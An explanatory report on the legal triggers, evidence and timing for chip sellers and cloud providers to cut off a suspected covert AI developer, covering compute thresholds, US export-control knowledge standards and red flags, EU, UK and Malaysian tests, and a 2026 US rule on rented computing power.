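# When to cut off chips and cloud computing from a suspected covert AI developer: legal triggers, evidence and timing

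## Who supplies computing power, and what a covert developer might be violating

Developers of the most capable AI models depend on specialised chips, which a small number of companies design, make and operate. Those companies, and the governments that regulate them, can therefore hold a developer back by cutting off its supply, either by halting new shipments or by closing its cloud account. The hard cases involve a covert developer, meaning an organisation that hides a large training run from those entitled to know about it, or hides that it is the real user of the computing power. Its suppliers (the firms that sell it chips or servers, or rent it computing power) rarely have proof of what it is doing, so they have to decide how much evidence justifies a cut-off and how long they can safely wait for more.

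Most of the law on cut-offs grew out of a US effort to keep advanced chips from China. The US government began restricting AI chips broadly in October 2022 and has tightened and loosened the rules several times since, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry. Laws on the safety of large models are newer and impose duties on developers rather than their suppliers.

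### How a training run works and how to measure it

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. Computers feed the model a very large amount of text or other data, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second.

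The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on large models, describes two ways to work out the count. One starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running

The other starts from the model. For most language models it comes to roughly:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists.

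Developers can use either method in the EU if the result is accurate to within 30%, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. A cloud company has the hardware figures for its own machines but usually no information about the model. Outsiders with neither kind of information must estimate the size of the training run from the finished model's performance. When Epoch AI tested that approach on models of known size, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, outsiders can't be sure a developer crossed a legal threshold unless it did so by a wide margin.

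Large runs need thousands of chips because a single chip is far too slow. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs at best about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The table below applies the hardware formula to a 100-day run and assumes each chip costs $34,000, the H100's price at release.

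| Size of run | What it corresponds to | H100s needed | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Threshold in the EU AI Act | about 2,900 | $100 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Threshold in California's law | about 29,000 | $1 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | xAI's Grok 4 | about 145,000 | $5 billion |

Grok 4's training run is the largest for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Newer models have probably passed it, since the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Large clusters are still necessary despite better chips. An analysis cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, and the rest to longer runs and faster hardware.

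The chips also have to work together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) said that large runs required chips in the same physical location, which makes them easier to find. That constraint has weakened. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) warns that a developer can spread a run over several clusters to hide its total size.

### What each supplier can see and stop

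Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for about half of the AI chips sold and two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. A chip designer knows its direct buyers, mostly cloud companies, server makers and distributors, but may have no record of who ends up using the chips. It can turn down an order, hold a shipment, or withhold software updates and technical support from chips already in use.

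Nearly all of these designers have their chips made by one foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which uses memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. TSMC has great power to stop a designer but almost none to stop a particular AI developer, because it knows whose design it is making and not where the chips will go. The US used that power against Huawei through export controls, and Huawei's AI chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips were roughly 6% of the total in 2025. A covert developer that can get enough Huawei chips is largely beyond the reach of a cut-off by Western suppliers.

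Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the chips in racks with networking and cooling. They see the order, the buyer and the delivery address, and they see the site if their engineers install the servers. They can hold a delivery, but if the buyer later resells the servers, the maker may learn of it only when someone asks for a repair.

The servers go to a data center. Its operator may own them, or may only rent floor space, power and cooling to the firm that owns them. An operator that only rents out space can measure how much electricity a tenant draws and can usually enter the building, so it knows that a large cluster is running. It may not know who logs in to the machines or what they are computing. It could cut the power, subject to its contract, but that would stop every customer using those machines.

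Cloud providers rent out computing power, and they are the best placed of all these firms to notice a training run and end it. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

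A provider has billing records and basic technical data on how heavily its hardware is used. Heim and colleagues argue that it could probably use these to tell training from inference (the everyday running of a finished model) and to measure how much computing power a job has consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not learn what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a given safety test. Providers generally say that they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so.

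Resellers and subsidiaries can sit between any two of these firms, so the account may not be in the name of anyone using the chips. Remote access (using chips in someone else's data center, usually by renting them) can also put the user and the hardware in different countries. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that openly rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tan considers that enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. The arithmetic above mostly supports this, since a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about seven years on that many chips. But a run on the same chips could pass the EU's 10^25 threshold, which triggers legal duties, in under two months.

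### Chips sold and chips rented

A seller loses control of a chip on delivery. Heim and Egan (2023) compared chip exports with cloud computing in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, written for the US government. They found that once a chip has left the country, there is no mechanism to monitor, alter or halt its use, and no direct control over who receives it next. Officials can punish a violation they discover, but the chip keeps working in the meantime.

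Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release. Ending sales therefore limits a developer's growth and deprives it of replacements, but does little to stop a training run already under way on chips it holds. Chips also don't always stay with their first buyer. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Engineers have proposed building controls into chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that sophisticated versions would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware.

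A provider that rents out computing power can restrict a customer's account or shut it off at any stage, which Heim and Egan saw as a reason to avoid blanket bans and keep watching instead. But a customer that has been saving copies of its partly trained model elsewhere can resume the run with another provider. Also, only the operator of the machines can cut off access. If that operator is a friend or affiliate of the covert developer, Nvidia cannot do it instead, and neither can a government without authority over the operator.

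### Barred computing power

Developing AI in secret is not necessarily unlawful, so what a supplier needs to establish depends on which rule it suspects the developer of breaking. US export controls affect suppliers most directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on chips and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a shipment needs a license under the EAR depends on the item, its destination, its user and its intended use. Much depends on whether a country is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For advanced AI chips, the location of the company's headquarters matters as well as the delivery address, so shipments to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia also need a license.

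None of this bans large training runs as such. The EAR restrict who gets computing power, and some of their provisions depend on its intended use, such as work on weapons. Their performance thresholds are based on a chip's speed, not the length or size of a training run. A US company can therefore secretly train a model of any size in Texas without violating export law. But a barred company that obtains even a few dozen controlled chips without a license may be party to a violation before it trains anything. The rules also have gaps. Tan points out that a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. As of May 2026, Chinese firms could also lawfully rent the chips they could not buy, but the US changed this in November with a rule on rented computing power.

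To show this type of violation, an investigator needs to identify the chips and their real recipient or user, and establish that the required license is missing. Corporate records and shipping papers may be enough to do this. The number of FLOP is mostly irrelevant, though a very large order gives a supplier more reason to ask who the real customer is.

### Unreported or unsafe large models

Laws on large models apply based on the model's size, generally regardless of the developer's nationality. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gave that threshold as of July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.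 The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover and demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall its model, as the Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, as Mondaq reported in *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

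California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Its threshold is higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, and the law covers anyone who trains such a model or starts to, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A bill in Congress would replace these state laws with federal rules, but it was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

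Under both the EU and the California law, a developer may lawfully pass a threshold but commits a violation if it then fails to meet the duties that follow. A cloud provider that has measured a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore also need to know that the EU AI Act applies and that the developer has not notified the Commission. The Act regulates only models that someone places on the EU market and excludes research and development before that point, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A developer that trains in secret and keeps the model to itself may therefore have no obligations to the Commission. Even where a breach is clear, the remedies in these laws apply to the developer, and neither law requires a chip seller or cloud company to stop serving it.

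### Limits under an international agreement

A future agreement between governments could cap the size of training runs or forbid some of them outright. A run that broke these rules would be a violation regardless of who owned the chips, and evidence of its size could be enough without proof of a false name or a missing form. No such agreement exists, so suppliers cannot yet cite a treaty limit as grounds for a cut-off. In late November 2026, a global deal on AI was still only an ambition in Brussels (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

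## When a supplier's own knowledge obliges it to stop

The law can require a supplier to stop supplying a customer before any official contacts it. Under the EAR, a sale, repair or loan can be a violation because of what the supplier knows about the customer or the chips. This is the fastest trigger for a cut-off, but it depends on the supplier noticing the warning signs and acting on them.

### What counts as knowledge

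The EAR give "knowledge" a wider meaning than it has in ordinary speech. BIS defines it as positive knowledge that something is so or is substantially certain to happen, or "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning the facts. So a chip seller that suspects a customer in Singapore of buying for a Chinese company, and tells its staff not to ask, may have knowledge in the legal sense without confirming the suspicion.

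In 2025 BIS settled a case based on what the exporter had reason to know, not just what it actually knew. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) calls this an escalation, although the standard has been in the EAR since 1996. The article traces the same wording to the US law on foreign bribery, where it covers companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid finding out.

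The definition doesn't give a percentage for "high probability". In 2004 BIS proposed replacing the phrase and adding a test of what a reasonable person would have known, but the wording had not changed by August 2026. Read literally, the definition concerns what the supplier itself was aware of, which gives some defence to a firm that missed an obvious warning sign. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* greatly limits that defence. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, and BIS may regard a company with no procedure for passing warnings up to senior staff as having blinded itself.

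Some violations don't require knowledge. An exporter that misclassifies a controlled chip and ships it to China without a license has broken the rules, whatever it believed. Knowledge matters most when the violation depends on facts that the customer controls and a covert developer hides, such as who will really use the chips and what for.

### From a red flag to a decision

An exporter that sees nothing unusual, and faces no specific requirement to check, can rely on what the customer tells it. It can no longer do so once there is a red flag, which is any abnormal circumstance suggesting that goods may be headed for a prohibited use, user or destination. BIS's general list of red flags includes a customer with little or no business background, a buyer who is evasive about whether the goods will stay in the country, and an order where the ultimate owner or user is uncertain. The list names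 advanced chips as a product for which a supplier would normally know the ultimate owner or user.

Once a supplier sees a red flag, BIS expects it to take these steps:

1. Inquire. The supplier has to look into the suspicious circumstances and ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination.
2. Keep the information coming. It must not tell its sales staff to steer customers away from these subjects. BIS would usually treat that as an aggravating factor in a penalty case.
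3. Re-evaluate everything it has learned. If it can now explain or justify the red flag, it may go ahead.
4. If it still has reasons for concern, either refrain from the transaction or put all the information to BIS and wait.

For the last step, a supplier can ask BIS by requesting an advisory opinion or applying for a license, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

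The procedure has no deadline, and its only standard of proof is a satisfactory explanation. BIS calls the inquiry a duty but also states that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. A supplier that goes ahead with an unresolved red flag therefore risks being found to have had knowledge, though going ahead does not by itself establish it. If the chips then reach a barred user, the unanswered questions become evidence against the supplier.

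A supplier that refuses the order has done what the rules require. Under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, people may report a suspected violation but have no general duty to do so. The customer can then take the same order to a competitor and give a more convincing explanation for it.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 extra red flags for AI chips. BIS published it on May 13, 2025, after finding that buyers were using shell companies and other intermediaries to get around the controls. Some of the red flags concern the customer's history, such as receiving no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or a sharp rise in imports since then. Others concern its identity, such as a website with almost nothing on it, a virtual office, or an address close to that of a company on a US restricted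 list. It is also a red flag if the supplier cannot find out where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters or where the chips will go. Two more apply when a data center does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, or when a cloud provider does not or cannot affirm that its users have no headquarters in China.

These signs vary a lot in strength. Having received no chips before October 2022 is a weak sign, because it is true of every company founded since then. A data center without enough power to run the chips its operator is buying is much stronger evidence, because there are few innocent explanations other than a construction delay.

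The guidance also recommends checking new customers, including their date of incorporation and ownership, and getting a written statement from the data center that the user may operate there. Site visits or independent audits are best practice. BIS considers that data centers able to run at least 10 megawatts of advanced servers deserve additional scrutiny, because they could give a great deal of computing power to someone training a model for a company in a country of concern.

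### Training AI models for Chinese companies

On the same day BIS set out when the training of a model can itself create a license requirement. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers three activities:

- supplying advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud provider, with knowledge that the provider will use them to train AI models for companies based in a D:5 country or Macau
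- handing over chips that a cloud provider already has to a new user or a new use, with knowledge that the new user will train such models on them
- any support or service by a "US person" (broadly, an American individual or company) with knowledge that it may assist such training.

All of them also require the supplier to have knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, meaning the intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of a country's armed forces.

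That condition is hard to meet, because suppliers rarely learn what a model is for, and a general-purpose model may have no settled use while it is still in training. A Chinese company that secretly trains a commercial chatbot does not meet it. Lawyers writing in Mondaq concluded that training for Chinese companies is not in itself a violation under the statement, but they thought it raised a red flag that a prohibited use was possible, so the supplier has to inquire. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* reads the phrase "for or on behalf of" as also covering indirect arrangements, which would include a developer that rents through a middleman.

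The item on US persons matters most to cloud companies. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no chips, software or technology. But the controls on US persons cover services, so they can apply to an American cloud provider that never exports a chip. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power requires no link to weapons.

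That rule also weakened one of BIS's general red flags, which concerned cloud providers that help a foreign company train a model whose weights (the parameters of the finished model) were under export control. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS has now removed the control on weights.

BIS can act against foreign companies on weaker grounds, even if they have violated nothing. It warned that it may add them to the Entity List for training models on behalf of companies in D:5 countries if those models "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses. Listed companies cannot receive controlled items without a license, so a data center in Malaysia could lose its supply of chips for hosting a training run that was lawful at the time.

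### Subsidiaries of Chinese companies

A model's purpose is hard to establish, but a company register usually shows where a buyer's parent is headquartered. The license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies took effect on November 17, 2023. In January 2025 BIS moved most of that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 the agency announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement had also lapsed.

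BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31, said that it had not. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) reports a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had by then acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips abroad. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that BIS has still not settled whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent". A supplier to a joint venture between a Chinese and a Japanese firm might therefore know every owner and still be unsure whether it needs a license.

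BIS was much more lenient about chips already in place. "Until further notice", its guidance does not require "bona fide" data center operators whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) takes this to include data centers that may have received the chips without a valid license. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define "bona fide".

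In effect, BIS confirmed that new shipments needed a license but let existing clusters keep running. An operator that set up a front company to obtain its chips could hardly rely on this leniency, and BIS can withdraw it at any time. The text mentions only data center operators, so it is unclear whether a chip maker that services their machines is protected too.

### Servicing chips after a violation

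Operators needed that reprieve because of General Prohibition Ten in the EAR. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, nobody may sell, finance, store, use, transport "or otherwise service" an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with it. No license exceptions apply. The U.S. Code contains nearly the same ban.

The prohibition still applies after the chips change hands. A company that had no part in the original violation commits its own if it knows about the first and repairs the servers anyway. Under BIS's red flags, a supplier that is asked to install, service or upgrade an item, and has reason to think the customer never obtained the license it needed, has to resolve the question before doing the work. The same applies if someone has altered the item for a more advanced use that would need a license.

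General Prohibition Ten does not mention software updates, but updating a chip's drivers or firmware is a way of maintaining it, and a company that supplies an update for a machine it knows to be smuggled would have trouble arguing otherwise. In practice, though, companies post many updates for anyone to download, and a supplier that can't tell who is downloading them has no knowledge about particular chips. Withholding support also works slowly, because a chip that is running well can keep running without it.

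The ban also applies to banks. Davis Polk describes BIS guidance under which officials can attribute knowledge to a bank that finances a transaction despite red flags. A covert developer that borrows money to buy chips could therefore lose its funding before its supplier cuts it off.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* (2025) warned the whole industry that certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, had probably been made in violation of US controls, and that anyone using them risked a violation too. After such a notice, a company can hardly claim it did not know this was likely. Mondaq's lawyers explain that a company wanting to use the chips should confirm with the supplier that the necessary licenses exist. If they do not, the company needs a waiver from BIS.

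### An order for 4,000 chips

Suppose a company registered eight months ago orders 4,000 H100s from a server maker. The company is in a country that chips can enter without a license. It has no track record, says it will rent the chips out, and refuses to name its customers. The order is worth $136 million at the H100's release price, and the cluster could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks.

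Nothing about this is unlawful so far, and the supplier may discuss the order. But it cannot simply take the customer's word, because it already has several red flags: the company is new, it has no history with advanced chips, and it is unclear who will use them. The customer's refusal to name its own customers is not conclusive, since a legitimate cloud provider may have promised them confidentiality. Such a provider can still affirm that none of them is headquartered in China, and if this one can't or won't, that is another red flag.

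The supplier should now hold the order and inquire. Following the May 2025 guidance, it would ask for:

- a copy of the business license, and the ownership of the company up to its ultimate parent
- the address where the chips will run
- a signed certification of the end user and end use
- a statement from the data center that it can house and power the servers.

The chips would draw about 5 megawatts before cooling, so the site may fall below the 10-megawatt threshold at which BIS advises extra scrutiny. That would not resolve concerns about the order, because the other red flags don't depend on the site's size.

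If the owner turns out to be a Danish utility, the data center confirms the arrangements, and an independent auditor sees the customer list, the supplier has its explanation and can ship. If the ownership records lead to a parent company in Shenzhen, the supplier must stop until it has a license.

The harder case is a customer that signs the certification but provides nothing to support it. BIS allows a supplier to rely on a customer's statements only until red flags oblige it to verify them, and a signature alone does very little to resolve those red flags. The supplier should refuse the order, or send the file to BIS and wait for an answer, even if it cannot prove that the customer is lying.

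If the supplier ships despite unresolved red flags, its legal position depends on who is behind the order. If all the users are lawful, no required license was missing and the supplier avoids a penalty despite its bad decision. If the real buyer is a Chinese company, the supplier has exported without a required license, and BIS can use the red flags to argue that it knew. The violation is complete once the chips have left, even if BIS takes two years to discover it. If the Chinese company is only a tenant of the data center, the November 2026 rule applies, which makes the data center's failure to provide enough customer information a red flag in itself, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

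A supplier that resolved every red flag before a sale may still have to stop servicing the equipment later. Suppose a repair request six months after delivery shows that half the servers are now in Shenzhen. General Prohibition Ten then bars the supplier from providing repairs, spare parts or upgrades for those machines, even though it made the sale in good faith. If the supplier thinks it may have committed a violation itself, it can disclose this to BIS by sending a short notice as soon as possible and a full account within 180 days. When BIS sets a penalty, it counts disclosure in the supplier's favour and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against it.

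### Penalties

A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require willfulness. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, they can reach $300,000 (a figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the order above, that would be $272 million.

Whether the maximum fine is enough to make a supplier stop depends on its profit and the risk of getting caught. A server maker with a 10% margin would earn $13.6 million on the sale, so the risk of the maximum fine outweighs the profit if there is more than a 5% chance that the order is illegal and BIS proves it. For a chip designer with a 50% margin, that chance would have to be above 25%. Both thresholds are higher if the supplier expects BIS to settle for less than the maximum.

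BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which could cost a firm that sells chips worldwide more than any fine. And officials can seize the goods.

### Tests in the EU, the UK and Malaysia

Other countries have similar triggers for goods not on their control lists, but they use different words for what the exporter must know. The table starts with the test that requires the least evidence.

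| Test | Where it applies | What the exporter must have |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspecting | UK, Malaysia, and EU states that choose to adopt it | Facts that give reason for suspicion |
| Awareness of a high probability | US | Facts that make a violation very likely, or signs that it avoided learning them |
| Aware | EU, UK | Knowledge of the prohibited use |

The EU and the UK also have an "informed" test, which requires no evidence from the exporter. The government tells the company that it needs a license, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter.

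In the EU, an exporter that is aware of a prohibited use must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require a license. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation does not define "aware" and has no equivalent of the US "high probability" wording, so its ordinary test probably needs stronger evidence than the US one. British law goes further for weapons of mass destruction, requiring an exporter with grounds for suspicion to get a license unless it has made all reasonable inquiries and satisfied itself that the suspicion is unfounded. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act covers anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that goods will go to a restricted activity. In July 2025 the Malaysian government applied the act to AI chips of US origin, and exporters must now give at least 30 days' notice before they leave or pass through the country.

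The start-up that won't name its customers might well give a supplier grounds for suspicion, but its silence alone would not amount to awareness of a high probability. The European tests could still be harder to meet in practice, because the suspicion has to concern weapons or, under some provisions, military use in a country under an arms embargo. A supplier in Germany or Britain that suspects only that a Chinese company is secretly training a chatbot has no duty to stop under these tests. An American supplier would have to stop if it knew that the chips were going to that company without a license.

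## The 2026 US rule on rented computing power

For several years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them abroad, because BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR.

The chip controls did not clearly change this. In October 2023 BIS required a license to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but the rule did not expressly cover a data center that bought chips for itself and rented them to such an entity. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as operators there built data centers to serve Chinese customers. Smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China, but a Chinese company that could rent chips had much less reason to smuggle them.

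BIS addressed rented computing power directly in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which applies while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and published it on November 19, when it took effect. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing the rule.

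### What triggers the license requirement

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a supplier to get a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if the supplier has knowledge that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to "covered companies". These are companies that have their headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved.

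Whether section 744.24 applies depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. Unlike BIS's 2025 policy statement on AI training, the section requires neither AI training nor a link to weapons or military intelligence. A Shanghai company that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to run a finished chatbot exceeds the threshold, but the rule doesn't cover a French company that rents 50,000 for a secret training run unless it is working for a covered company.

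Applying the rule requires evidence of how much computing power a customer uses and who the customer is. Usage is easy to establish because a cloud provider's billing records show it for each account. The customer's identity may be harder to establish if a covert developer has worked hard to hide it.

The threshold applies to the data center's services, not the size of the shipment. Under the wording quoted in The National Law Review, a data center that already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company cannot receive even a small batch of new chips without a license, apparently even if the new chips are for a local hospital. An operator with one large Chinese customer therefore puts its whole supply of American hardware at risk. The section also covers the software and technology associated with the chips, so a supplier may need a license to provide some of these for machines already installed.

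Data centers inside the United States are outside the rule's terms, because chips installed there have not left the country.

BIS will decide license applications for rented chips case by case, and no license exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS generally presumes it will refuse direct sales to covered companies, apart from a limited route for slower chips. BIS could therefore allow a Chinese company to rent hardware that it would not let the company buy.

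### The threshold in chips

To calculate TPP, BIS multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each of the numbers it is working on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length largely cancels out that advantage. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP of one H100 = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

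Chips needed = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center therefore passes the threshold when it provides covered companies with 758 H100s. The number is lower for newer chips, as these figures from The National Law Review show.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

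Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will cover smaller and smaller rentals as chips improve.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in 2024. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. The cluster totaled about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia total roughly 83 million TPP if they are B200s, nearly seven times the threshold.

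WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has formally rescinded, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold. At their release price, 758 H100s would cost about $26 million. They would draw around 1 megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the data center size at which BIS's 2025 guidance advised extra scrutiny.

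The threshold is even lower relative to what a leading developer needs. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 50 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Any covered company that rents enough chips in one place to train a frontier model is far above the threshold, and so are some that only want to run a busy app. But the rule limits how much computing power a company can use at once, while the EU and California thresholds are based on the total operations in a training run. A provider that measures only one of these quantities can't tell whether a customer has crossed a threshold based on the other.

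Law firms also describe the sum differently. Holland & Knight describes it as the computing power that a data center provides to covered companies, in the plural. Katten describes it as the power provided to a single company, and advises operators to keep a tally for each customer group. A data center with several small Chinese tenants might need a license under the first reading but not the second. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold and how chips in different places count towards it as key issues for companies to raise in their comments to BIS.

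BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. If an operator provides a covered company with 400 H100s in Sweden and another 400 in Finland, and the two sites work as one, their combined 12.7 million TPP puts the operator over the threshold. This partly addresses Tan's warning that developers can spread a run over several clusters to hide its size. A chip supplier therefore also has to ask about sites it has never delivered to.

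### Asking about the customer's customers

A chip supplier rarely deals with the people who rent its chips, so the rule makes the supplier collect information from the data center about the center's own know-your-customer checks (inquiries into who its customers are, who owns them and what they will do with the product). These checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to The National Law Review, BIS included control as well as ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

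If the data center refuses to answer, or can't, that is a red flag, and the supplier "presumptively" knows about a prohibited use unless it finds information that shows otherwise before going ahead. This is stricter than BIS's general guidance, which treats an unresolved red flag as evidence of knowledge but not proof of it.

Under section 744.24, the start-up that ordered 4,000 H100s and won't name its customers could not get the chips just by saying that the names are confidential. Showing that most of its customers are European would not be enough either, because the cluster would exceed the threshold if covered companies rented just 19% of it. The start-up could keep the names private if an independent auditor's report satisfied the supplier, although BIS might want to see more than the auditor's conclusion.

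The presumption will produce some false alarms. A data center may be unable to answer because of a contract, a privacy law or poor record-keeping, and the supplier will have to treat it like one that is hiding a Chinese developer. But the presumption also lets a supplier act quickly, because it can hold a shipment without first proving who is behind an account, and it means a covert developer gains nothing if its host doesn't answer.

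Tracing ownership is not always enough, because the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a covered company. Holland & Knight quote the preamble (BIS's explanation of the rule), which extends this to a customer elsewhere that trains models for a covered company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. This clearly covers someone who rents chips on a Chinese developer's behalf. The reference to providing models is much broader and, read literally, could include a Korean software firm that rents a cluster in Japan and sells a Chinese bank access to its model. The data center would find nothing unusual in the firm's ownership records and would learn of the problem only by asking who the firm's customers were.

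### The exception for recommender systems

The rule makes one exception based on how the customer uses the chips. It requires no license for computing power used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content to users. Online retailers and social media companies use such systems, and BIS believes they don't pose the same threat to national security. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify.

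The supplier must file a report with BIS to use the exception. According to Katten, the report includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier has carried out. The exception is the only part of the rule that depends on evidence about the workload, and billing records are poor evidence of that. A customer could say its cluster runs a recommender system and train a language model on it, so a supplier that relies on the exception has good reason to ask for technical proof or a right to audit.

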